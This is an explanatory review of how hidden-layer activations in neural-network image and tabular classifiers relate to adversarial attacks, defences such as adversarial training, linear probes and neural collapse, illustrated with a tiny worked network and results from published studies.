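# Hidden-layer activations as a signal for attacking, defending and explaining neural-network classifiers

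## Neurons, activations and adversarial examples

A neural-network classifier is a program that takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the measurements in a patient's file, and returns one label from a fixed list. It computes many intermediate numbers between the input and the label, called hidden activations, which ordinary users never see. Researchers have tried to use these numbers to explain why a network chose a label, to build inputs that fool it, and to detect such inputs.

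Inputs that fool a classifier are called adversarial examples. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a good classifier can misclassify an image after a change so slight that a person would hardly notice it. Most later work also deals with images, though some uses small tables of data.

### From input to label

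A network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)=\max(0,a)$, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. In a feed-forward network, numbers pass only from input to output. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

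The vector of all activations in layer $l$ for an input $x$ is the layer representation, $f_l(x)$. Starting from $f_0(x)=x$, each layer computes

$$f_l(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_l\,f_{l-1}(x)+b_l\big),$$

where $W_l$ holds the layer's weights and $b_l$ its biases. The last layer usually skips the ReLU and produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, $z(x)$, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

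$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

Cross-entropy, $J(x,y)=-\log p_y(x)$, measures how badly the network did on an input $x$ whose true class is $y$. It is close to zero when the network gives the true class nearly all the probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the weights to lower $J$, while an attacker can keep the weights fixed and adjust the input to raise it.

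### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

The larger $h$ names the class, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ double as the logits. All this network does is compare its two inputs.

For the input (0.6, 0.5), the difference $x_1-x_2$ is 0.1, so $h_1=0.1$. The ReLU sets the opposite difference, −0.1, to zero. The layer representation is (0.1, 0), and the network predicts class 1 with a softmax probability of 0.525 and a cross-entropy of 0.644.

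Lowering the first input by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 gives (0.54, 0.56). The layer representation becomes (0, 0.02), and the prediction flips to class 2, even though the probability of class 1 falls only to 0.495 and the cross-entropy rises only to 0.703.

An adversarial example needs a true label that the small change doesn't affect. If the label here depended only on which number is bigger, the network would have made no mistake, since 0.56 is bigger than 0.54. So suppose the two numbers are readings from an object that belongs to class 1 regardless of the second decimal place. With photographs, the person looking at the picture supplies the true label.

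Real images can be misclassified after a far smaller shift than 0.06 on inputs of about 0.5. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple reason. Suppose a neuron has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$. If every input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. In the tiny network $m=1$ and $n=2$, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.06 moves the difference by 0.12, from 0.1 to −0.02. With a thousand inputs and weights of the same size, an $\epsilon$ of 0.00012 would move it by the same amount. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ReLU networks are close enough to linear to show the same effect.

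### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change an attack may make to the input, measured by a chosen distance. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the $L_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. For example, the perturbation (−0.06, 0.06) has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.06 and an $L_2$ size of about 0.085. For photographs, a common $L_\infty$ budget in work on attacking unseen models is 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual 0–255 scale of pixel brightness. Such budgets are an imperfect proxy for whether two images look the same to a person, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* for every distance they use.

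An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, but they differ greatly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with a thousand classes, where an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) avoids such minor errors by targeting the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

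NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between. A white-box attacker may also know about the system's defences, and an attacker who knows about a defence and plans around it is called an adaptive attacker.

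A black-box attacker cannot compute gradients on the model under attack, called the target model, but can compute them on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect. The word "target" here has nothing to do with the target class of a targeted attack. An adversarial example transfers when it succeeds against a model it was not made for.

### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from the same 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes one step:

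$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

Each component of the gradient $\nabla_x J$ is the rate at which the loss changes as that input coordinate increases. FGSM uses only the signs of these components and moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. In the tiny network, the gradient at (0.6, 0.5) is about (−0.475, 0.475). Its signs are (−1, 1), so FGSM with $\epsilon=0.06$ moves the input to (0.54, 0.56).

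A single long step relies on the gradient at the starting point, which in a deep network may be misleading a short distance away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputed the gradient at each. This is iterated FGSM, or I-FGSM:

$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big\}.$$

The clipping pulls every coordinate back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and keeps pixels in their valid range. The extra steps make no difference on the tiny network, where three steps of 0.02 end at the same (0.54, 0.56) because the signs never change.

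Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running memory of past gradients. Their momentum version, MI-FGSM, uses

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}),$$

with $g_0=0$ and $\alpha=\epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past survives, and $\mu=0$ gives back I-FGSM. Dividing by the $L_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, stops a step with an unusually large gradient from swamping the rest. For a targeted attack one puts the desired class into $J$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

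In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the I-FGSM step from random starting points inside the budget and projects the result back into the budget after each step. They ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

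The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that works, with no fixed budget. It minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta)-z_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big),$$

where $t$ is the class the attacker wants, $c$ balances the two terms, and $\kappa$ demands extra confidence in the wrong answer. With $\kappa=0$ the second term vanishes as soon as class $t$ draws level with the best of the others. Carlini and Wagner tried seven objectives before choosing this one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, cross-entropy needed roughly a quarter more distortion than the gap between logits. So what the attacker optimises can matter a good deal, even when the network, the image and the optimiser stay the same.

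### Transfer

An attack that works best on a known model can work poorly on an unknown one. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and, usually, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that each model misclassified. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, like the surrogate, while ViT is a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture.

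| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

I-FGSM almost always succeeds against the surrogate but is the worst of the three methods on every other model. Dong and colleagues had seen the same pattern nine years earlier and attributed it to overfitting, in which the small greedy steps settle into a peak of the loss that is specific to the surrogate. Momentum carries the search past some of those peaks. MI-FGSM is no longer the strongest method, but new methods are still compared with it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), for instance, reports a variant that beats it on average on every model tried.

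*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that transfer rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. In the original experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, examples for one small digit classifier fooled a larger one only 6.6% of the time, but stronger random noise fooled it 0% of the time. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google and trained simple surrogates on the answers. The two services misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples built on those surrogates.

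Dong and colleagues say that a perturbation made for one model can work on another because different models learn similar boundaries between the classes. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gives some evidence for this in its finding that surrogates whose perturbations transferred less well also agreed less often with the target model on the signs of the gradient. This is a correlation, though, and the paper offers it only as a possible explanation.

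### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on correctly labelled adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST and cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The result was weaker than it looked because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports, early adversarial training relied on gradient masking. The network's gradients had become uninformative, but a different attack could still find adversarial examples.

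Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD instead, and wrote the goal as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the weights $\theta$ in the ordinary way on the inputs the attack produces. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks tested.

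Defended models have become more robust since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 of them from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images attacked with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The best undefended models reach 99.5% on clean images. On average, the defended models' clean accuracy was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points lower than that of undefended networks with the same or a similar architecture, depending on the benchmark. NIST still lists adversarial training among the most promising defences, but notes that it reduces clean accuracy.

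Early researchers also perturbed hidden activations during training, with mixed results. Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations of the higher layers more useful than perturbations of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when activations had no upper limit, the network learned to make them so large that the perturbations became insignificant.

### Four questions about activations

Every attack described so far uses the output loss, which the attacker computes from the network's final scores. The gradient passes back through the hidden layers to reach the input, but the attacker sets no goal for the activations there. In *Exploiting neuron activation values for creating adversarial examples*, van der Blij (2021) saw this as a waste of information. She and several other researchers have designed attacks that target the activations, while others have built detectors, rules that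 use the activations to flag an input as adversarial.

Whether any of this is a good idea depends on four questions. The tiny network is enough to show how the answer can be yes to one and no to another.

1. **Do activations carry information about the class?** In the tiny network they do: $h_1$ is above zero exactly when the prediction is class 1.
2. **Do they cause the prediction?** Add a third hidden neuron that copies $h_1$, and give it an outgoing weight of zero. Its activation is just as informative about the class as $h_1$, and has no effect on the output.
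3. **Are they a good thing to attack?** At (0.6, 0.5), $h_2$ sits on the flat part of the ReLU. An attacker who tried to raise it directly would get a gradient of zero and no idea which way to move, although raising $h_2$ above $h_1$ is precisely what flips the class. The output loss gets there by way of $h_1$.
4. **Do they betray an attack?** The adversarial input (0.54, 0.56) has the layer representation (0, 0.02). So does (0.50, 0.52), which nobody has tampered with, and a detector that works from $h_1$ and $h_2$ alone must treat the two inputs alike.

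## Whether hidden activations separate the classes

In the tiny network, one activation is enough to tell the classes apart. Trained networks are rarely that simple, and whether their activations separate the classes depends partly on what "separate" means. Researchers have measured three kinds of separation.

Some studies measure how well single neurons separate the classes. A neuron's class density is the estimated probability distribution of its activation over the inputs of one class, and the neuron separates two classes to the extent that their densities don't overlap. Other studies train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from a whole layer's representation while the network's weights stay fixed. The most demanding test is whether each class forms a tight cluster of nearly identical layer representations, with a clear gap to every other class.

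Tight clusters guarantee a successful probe, because assigning each input to the nearest cluster centre is a linear rule. But a probe can also succeed without tight clusters. Suppose the two inputs of the tiny network range between 0 and 1 and always lie exactly 0.1 apart. Either number alone is a poor guide to which is larger, yet a probe that subtracts one from the other is always right.

### Class densities of single neurons

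Van der Blij first trained a network with a single hidden neuron on the Iris dataset, which holds four measurements for each of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. The network reached 97% accuracy. The neuron's activation was 0 for every flower of the first species and averaged about 3 for the second and just over 6 for the third. The activations for the last two species overlap, with some flowers of the second above 5 and some of the third below 5.

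To turn such a sample into a density she used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every observed activation $a_i$ and averages the bumps:

$$\hat f(a)=\frac{1}{n\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{a-a_i}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the bump, in her case a normal curve, and $\beta$ is the bandwidth, which sets how wide each bump is. Too small a bandwidth gives a spike at every data point, while too large a one smears real differences away. She set it by Silverman's rule of thumb,

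$$\beta=0.9\,\min\!\left(\sigma,\frac{\mathrm{IQR}}{1.34}\right)n^{-1/5},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sample and IQR is the interquartile range, the width of its middle half. For 50 normally distributed activations with a standard deviation of 1, the bandwidth is about 0.41. For 5,000 of them it shrinks to 0.16.

The rule suits bell-shaped data, and ReLU activations often aren't bell-shaped. If more than three quarters of a class's activations are zero, the interquartile range is zero, so the bandwidth is zero and the formula divides by zero. This happens with the first Iris species, so a working program needs a minimum bandwidth. Even then, half of a bump centred on zero lies below zero, where ReLU activations can't fall.

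Activations separate the classes less clearly on harder data, such as the Pima Indian Diabetes dataset, which has eight measurements for each of 768 people, 268 of whom have diabetes. In a network with two hidden layers of two neurons, which reached 75% accuracy, one neuron in each layer clearly responded differently to the two groups and the other barely did. In a network with three layers of five neurons, van der Blij judged by eye that about half the neurons held meaningful information about the class.

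### What the significance test measures

For larger networks, she used the Mann–Whitney U test instead of judging by eye. For one neuron and two classes, the test in effect pairs every input of one class with every input of the other and counts how often the first has the higher activation. If the neuron doesn't distinguish the classes, this should happen in about half the pairs. She ran the test for every neuron and every pair of classes, and recorded the share of tests with a p-value below 0.05. The table gives that share averaged over five networks, each with two hidden layers. The adversarially trained networks learned from a mixture of ordinary inputs and PGD examples.

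| Dataset | Examples | Classes | Hidden neurons | Natural training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 2 | 40 | 0.724 | 0.681 |
| Breast Cancer | 569 | 2 | 30 | 0.968 | 0.949 |
| Handwritten Digits | 5,620 | 10 | 50 | 0.941 | 0.919 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 10 | 200 | 0.962 | 0.961 |

If no neuron distinguished any classes, about 5% of the comparisons would pass by chance. The observed shares are far higher, so most neurons in these networks respond differently to different classes, though the test doesn't measure how large the differences are.

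Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, has 6,000 training images per class. If the test used all of them, a neuron would pass if one class had the higher activation in at least about 51% of the pairs. For two normal densities of equal width, that corresponds to means 0.04 standard deviations apart. A classifier using this neuron alone to choose between the two classes would be right 50.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So a share of 0.962 is compatible with densities that overlap almost completely, though it doesn't show that they do. Reporting the percentage of pairs alongside the p-value would have settled whether they do.

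Sample size may also explain some of the differences between datasets. With all 768 people in the Diabetes data, the threshold is about 54% of pairs instead of 51%, so weak differences are more likely to fall below it. Sample size can't explain all of the differences, since the Breast Cancer dataset is the smallest of the four and has the highest share. Its classes are easier to tell apart, and the networks reach about 92% accuracy on it, compared with 60–71% on Diabetes.

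The test can also miss a perfect separation. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 for every input of class A, and outputs 1 for half of class B and 3 for the other half. Class A has the higher activation in exactly half the pairs, so the test detects no difference. A density estimate would separate the two classes without error.

Adversarial training lowers every share, by 0.043 on Diabetes and by 0.001 on Fashion-MNIST. Van der Blij suggested that these drops might help explain why her attack, which uses the class densities, did worse on adversarially trained networks, but she thought they were too small to say how much. Her averages also lack any measure of variation across the five networks.

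The count sensibly excludes dead neurons, which output zero for every input, so the shares describe only the live part of each network. A live neuron can still output zero for a whole class. The single Iris neuron does so for the first species, and because it is active for most of the other flowers, zero is the output that best indicates that species.

### Combining neurons into a class estimate

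A neuron's activation can favour one class even when the class densities overlap. In a simplified example, the single Iris neuron's densities for the second and third species are normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 and 6. An activation of 5 is two standard deviations from the first centre and one from the second, where the densities are 0.054 and 0.242. Dividing each density by their sum gives estimated probabilities of 0.18 for the second species and 0.82 for the third, or odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favour of the third.

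With $m$ neurons, van der Blij made this calculation for each neuron, multiplied the results, and rescaled them to add up to one:

$$P(c\mid a_1,\dots,a_m)\ \propto\ \prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\hat f_{j,c}(a_j)}{\sum_{c'}\hat f_{j,c'}(a_j)}.$$

Here $\hat f_{j,c}$ is the density of neuron $j$ for class $c$. On Iris, with four hidden neurons, this estimate usually gave one species a probability close to 1, usually the correct one. A dead neuron doesn't change the probabilities because it multiplies every class's score by the same number.

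The formula assumes that all classes are equally common, which is true of Iris but not of the Diabetes data, where 500 of the 768 people don't have the disease. More seriously, it assumes that the neurons are independent once the class is known. This naive Bayes assumption is unlikely to hold for neurons in one network, because they all compute their activations from the same input.

Ten exact copies of the Iris neuron hold no more information than one, but the formula multiplies their odds of 4.5 to 1 together and gives about 3.3 million to 1. Here the copies inflate the confidence without changing the favoured species, but redundancy can change that too. A different neuron that favoured the second species by 20 to 1 would outweigh one copy of the Iris neuron, but not three, whose combined odds are 90 to 1. So a high estimated probability may mostly reflect how many neurons repeat one another.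 In large networks the products become tiny, so van der Blij took logarithms, which helps with the arithmetic but doesn't change the assumption.

The naive Bayes formula also discards information, because it ignores correlations between neurons. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) builds a graph for each class, showing which neurons in a layer tend to rise and fall together on inputs of that class. The average graphs of different classes move further apart late in training, so the correlations differ between classes and could help to identify the class.

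### Probing a whole layer

A linear probe learns how to weigh the neurons against one another, so it has no need to assume that they are independent. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached one to each of many layers. For layer $l$ the probe computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(V_l f_l(x)+c_l\big),$$

and training adjusts only $V_l$ and $c_l$ to lower the cross-entropy. No gradient passes back into the network, so the probe measures it without changing it. Because the probe is linear, this training problem has no bad local minima to get stuck in.

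The main test used ResNet-50, a network of 16 blocks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The probe's error on unseen images was 0.99 at the input, hardly better than guessing, and fell to 0.88 after three blocks, 0.76 after seven, 0.51 after 13 and 0.31 after the last. It rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77. Inception-v3 showed a similar pattern.

Some of this improvement may come from how it was measured. Early layers have too many activations for a probe to handle, so Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of ResNet-50, a grid of activations from one filter, into a single number. That gave the first probes 256 numbers and the last ones 2,048, and it discarded all information about position in the image. A probe that kept this information might have done better on the early layers.

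The rise looks odd at first, because a layer can't add information about the label. It computes its output from the previous layer alone, so

$$I\big(y;f_{l+1}(x)\big)\le I\big(y;f_l(x)\big),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. What a layer can do is put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Give the tiny network a new task, which is to decide whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 0.3. The "similar" inputs form a diagonal band with "different" inputs on both sides of it, and no straight line can separate the two. But $h_1+h_2$ equals $|x_1-x_2|$, so in the hidden layer a threshold of 0.3 solves the task. The hidden layer has lost information, since nobody could recover $x_1$ and $x_2$ from it, and the class has become easier to read.

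Training requires linear separability only in the last hidden layer, because the network's output layer is a linear classifier. Alain and Bengio regard the separability of earlier layers as a by-product, and they do not fully explain why it grows so steadily with depth.

### Probes on untrained networks

A probe's accuracy may not be a result of training, because a probe can separate classes well even in an untrained network. In Alain and Bengio's experiment on MNIST digits, a probe on the raw pixels made about 8% errors, while a probe further along the same network, with its weights still random, made about 2%. Most of the gain came after the first ReLU.

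*Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) gives a mathematical argument that a random non-linear layer is likely to make classes easier to separate with a linear rule if it has more neurons than its input has dimensions. The benefit is smaller when the classes are already nearly separable. A wide layer gives the probe many different non-linear transformations of the input to combine, and some combination will often separate the classes.

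A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. On hard data, the untrained copy may contribute nothing to the probe's accuracy. When Alain and Bengio probed Inception-v3 at the start of its training on ImageNet, all the probes had errors of about 100%. Large probes can also memorise their training examples, so only their error on new inputs counts.

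Probes can also find parts of a trained network that do nothing useful. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network for MNIST, far deeper than the task needs, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half, even though its weights weren't zero. A low training loss would not have revealed this. A probe's success is weaker evidence that a layer is useful, because a probe can succeed on activations that the rest of the network ignores.

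### How depth matters in other networks

Class separability can stop improving before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found that sufficiently deep image classifiers split into two parts. The early layers make the classes linearly separable, and the remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the representation and hardly affect accuracy. The length of the tunnel depends on the network's capacity relative to the difficulty of the task, which may explain why a much deeper network than ResNet-50 can still use all its layers on a hard enough problem. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), the accuracy of probes on ResNet-152 for 300 classes peaked only at the very end of the network.

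The layers at which classes separate also depend on the network's architecture. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues compared the average angle between representations of the same class with the average angle between those of different classes, using networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In VGG19, the classes became well separated from about the fifth measured layer. In DenseNet-121, this happened only near the end, from about layer 16 of 22. The two networks had almost the same test accuracy, 96.43% and 96.67%, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell which layers separate the classes.

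Vision transformers add a further choice of where to probe. A transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each by a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. Each block first mixes information between patches and then runs a small feed-forward network on each patch separately. Researchers usually probe the block's output, but they could also probe any step inside it.

In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) used 11 image datasets to probe a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The last layers were the best place to probe after the network was fine-tuned on the new images, but without fine-tuning, the middle layers did better on images unlike its training images. On CIFAR-10 images with added speckle noise, the best probe on a block's output reached 59.80% accuracy, and the best probe on the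 activations inside a feed-forward network reached 63.35%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the block output did better, with 92.07% against 85.30%.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), a much larger follow-up, tested 15 vision models on 18 datasets. The activations inside a feed-forward network gave the best probe in 64.8% of the 270 model-dataset combinations, compared with 5.9% for a block's output. For models with 307 million parameters, the best location beat the final output by 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points on average, depending on the model family. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers picked the best location after looking at the test results. The feed-forward activations also usually outnumber the outputs, which may favour them for the same reason that wide random layers help.

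Both papers attribute the weakness of the last layers to the mismatch between the old and new images. In the larger study, the gain from choosing the best location rose with the difficulty of the dataset, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dataset on which the usual probe already scores 99.6% leaves almost no room for a gain. A more direct test trained the probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones. As the corruption increased, the gain grew and the best layer moved earlier. These results suggest that late layers specialise in the distinctions they were trained to make, and that a layer can separate one set of classes well and another badly.

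### Neural collapse

In some networks, the activations near the output have much more structure than linear separability requires. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers long after the classifiers had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The activations in the last hidden layer gradually approached a very simple geometric arrangement, which the researchers named neural collapse.

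Let $h$ be the last hidden layer's representation of an input, $\mu_c$ its average over the training images of class $c$, and $\mu$ its average over all of them. There are $C$ classes of equal size. Papyan and colleagues describe four conditions:

1. The variation within each class vanishes, so every training image of class $c$ ends up at $\mu_c$.
2. The vectors $\mu_c-\mu$ all have the same length, and every pair of them forms the same angle, with cosine $-1/(C-1)$.
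3. The output weights of each class point in the same direction as $\mu_c-\mu$.
4. The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to $h$.

The angle in the second condition is the largest by which $C$ vectors can all be separated from one another. When scaled to length one, the vectors add up to zero because $\mu$ is their centre. The squared length of their sum is then $0=C+C(C-1)\cos\theta$, which gives $\cos\theta=-1/(C-1)$. With two classes, the vectors point in opposite directions. With three they are 120° apart, with ten about 96°, and with a thousand barely more than 90°.

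The fourth condition follows from the others. Expanding the squared distance to a class mean gives

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2=\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2-2\langle h-\mu,\ \mu_c-\mu\rangle+\lVert\mu_c-\mu\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class. The last term is too, because the class means are equally far from $\mu$. The nearest class is therefore the one with the largest inner product in the middle term. When the output weights point along $\mu_c-\mu$ and the biases match, that inner product is the network's score for the class, up to a constant factor.

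Papyan and colleagues tracked these conditions in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. All the measures kept moving towards collapse after the training error was practically zero. Test accuracy usually rose a little over the same period, but on ImageNet it fell from 65.41% to 64.45% for the ResNet and from 65.04% to 62.38% for the DenseNet.

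They also attacked the networks with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label. After longer training, DeepFool generally needed a larger change, but adversarial examples didn't disappear. There is no reason they should have, because the four conditions describe where training images end up in the last layer and don't limit how far a small change to an image can move its representation.

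### Where collapse is weak or absent

The original experiments used stochastic gradient descent and did not augment the training data with randomly cropped or flipped copies of the images. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, points out that this common practice adds variety within each class and so works against collapse. Rupa also found that cross-entropy loss produced collapse too slowly in her own setup. The network classified every training image correctly from the tenth pass through the data, yet after 600 passes the variation within classes was still more than 7.6% of the variation between them. She had to switch to a squared-error loss to get it below 1%.

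The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, can by itself determine whether neural collapse emerges. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did about 3,900 training runs on two convolutional architectures for *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*. Collapse emerged with plain gradient descent and with Adam, but not with AdamW, a variant of Adam. All three can use weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Adam adds this pull to the gradient before rescaling it, while AdamW applies it to the weights separately.

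It is hard to tell whether a network has collapsed, because in practice the measures level off somewhat above zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for a necessary condition for collapse. In a collapsed network, the output weights of the classes line up with the centred class means, which add up to zero, so the output weights must add up to zero too. In one comparison on Fashion-MNIST, their measure of this sum ended at 0.0002 with gradient descent and 0.34 with Adam. With AdamW, it grew during training and ended at 5.33.

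The AdamW network still clustered its classes to a degree. Its measure of variation within classes fell by 97% during training, to 0.20, compared with 0.04 for Adam. It also made practically no mistakes on the training images. Since the output layer is a linear classifier, the classes were linearly separable in the last hidden layer, which shows that a network can separate its classes without collapsing.

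Vision transformers seem to meet the conditions only partly. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, measured them in three sizes of transformer on ImageNet. The measures improved sharply in the last few layers, but variation within classes ended well above zero, at 0.546, 0.510 and 0.468 from the smallest model to the largest. The spacing of the class means was closest to the ideal in the middle-sized model, with a gap of 1.679, against 3.420 for the small model and 4.173 for the large one. The large model also needed more layers to make the classes readable, and at layer 8 a probe reached 28.9% accuracy on it, compared with 60.4% on the middle-sized model. Definitions of these measures vary between papers, so Krishna Kumar's figures are not directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues'.

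The activations of new images may not collapse even when those of training images do. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 failed to collapse on test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training set went with worse test performance. This matters in practice because the inputs that need explaining or checking are nearly always new. Earlier layers are less useful still because collapse is weaker there, as *Topological Neural Collapse* notes.

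### Misclassified inputs

So far, "class" has meant the true class. When the network misclassifies an input, the activations tend to match the predicted class instead. In the one-neuron Iris network, three flowers of the second species had unusually high activations, and the network labelled them as the third species. Another flower of the second species had an unusually low activation, and the network labelled it as the first.

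In a network with one hidden neuron, the output depends on the flower only through that neuron's activation, so two flowers with the same activation must get the same label, whatever their species. In the larger networks, van der Blij found that misclassified inputs still stood out from correctly classified ones, but only in some neurons. Activations in earlier layers are less closely tied to the final label, because later layers can still change the outcome.

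In their study of collapse in the last hidden layer of large networks, Papyan and colleagues found that the network's predictions on test images increasingly matched the nearest-mean rule as training went on. This rule assigns an image to the class whose mean activation is closest. To the extent that the rule holds, a misclassified image lies closer to the mean of the wrong class than to the mean of its own. A class estimate from such a layer will therefore mostly repeat the network's mistakes and be of little use for checking its predictions.

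An input can be nearest to a class without being typical of it. *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) presents a tool that displays the density of each neuron's activations for each class. The paper tests it on a picture of a cat that a VGG16 network labelled a dog after an attacker changed one pixel. In the last two layers, the densities for cats and dogs looked much alike, but the altered cat's activations were quite unlike those of most dogs. This single image was chosen as an illustration and proves little about attacks in general.

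The Iris neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose an unusual flower gives it an activation of 12. The nearest class mean is 6, so the flower is labelled as the third species. With the two normal densities from before, the odds in favour of that species are about 6 billion to 1. Yet 12 is six standard deviations from that species' mean, and almost no real flower of either species would produce it. Dividing each density by their sum gives the third species a probability close to 1 even though both densities are almost zero.

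## What an activation explains about a prediction

If a neuron is nearly always high for dogs and low for cats, it is tempting to say that the network called a photograph a dog because that neuron was high. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The neuron's activation differs between the classes.
2. The network uses that difference to choose a class.
3. So the activation helps to explain the prediction.

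Class densities and linear probes are evidence for step 1 only. Step 2 can fail even when step 1 holds. In the tiny network, for example, $h_3$ is a copy of $h_1$, but its outgoing weight is zero, so fixing it at 0 or at 1,000 would not change any logit.

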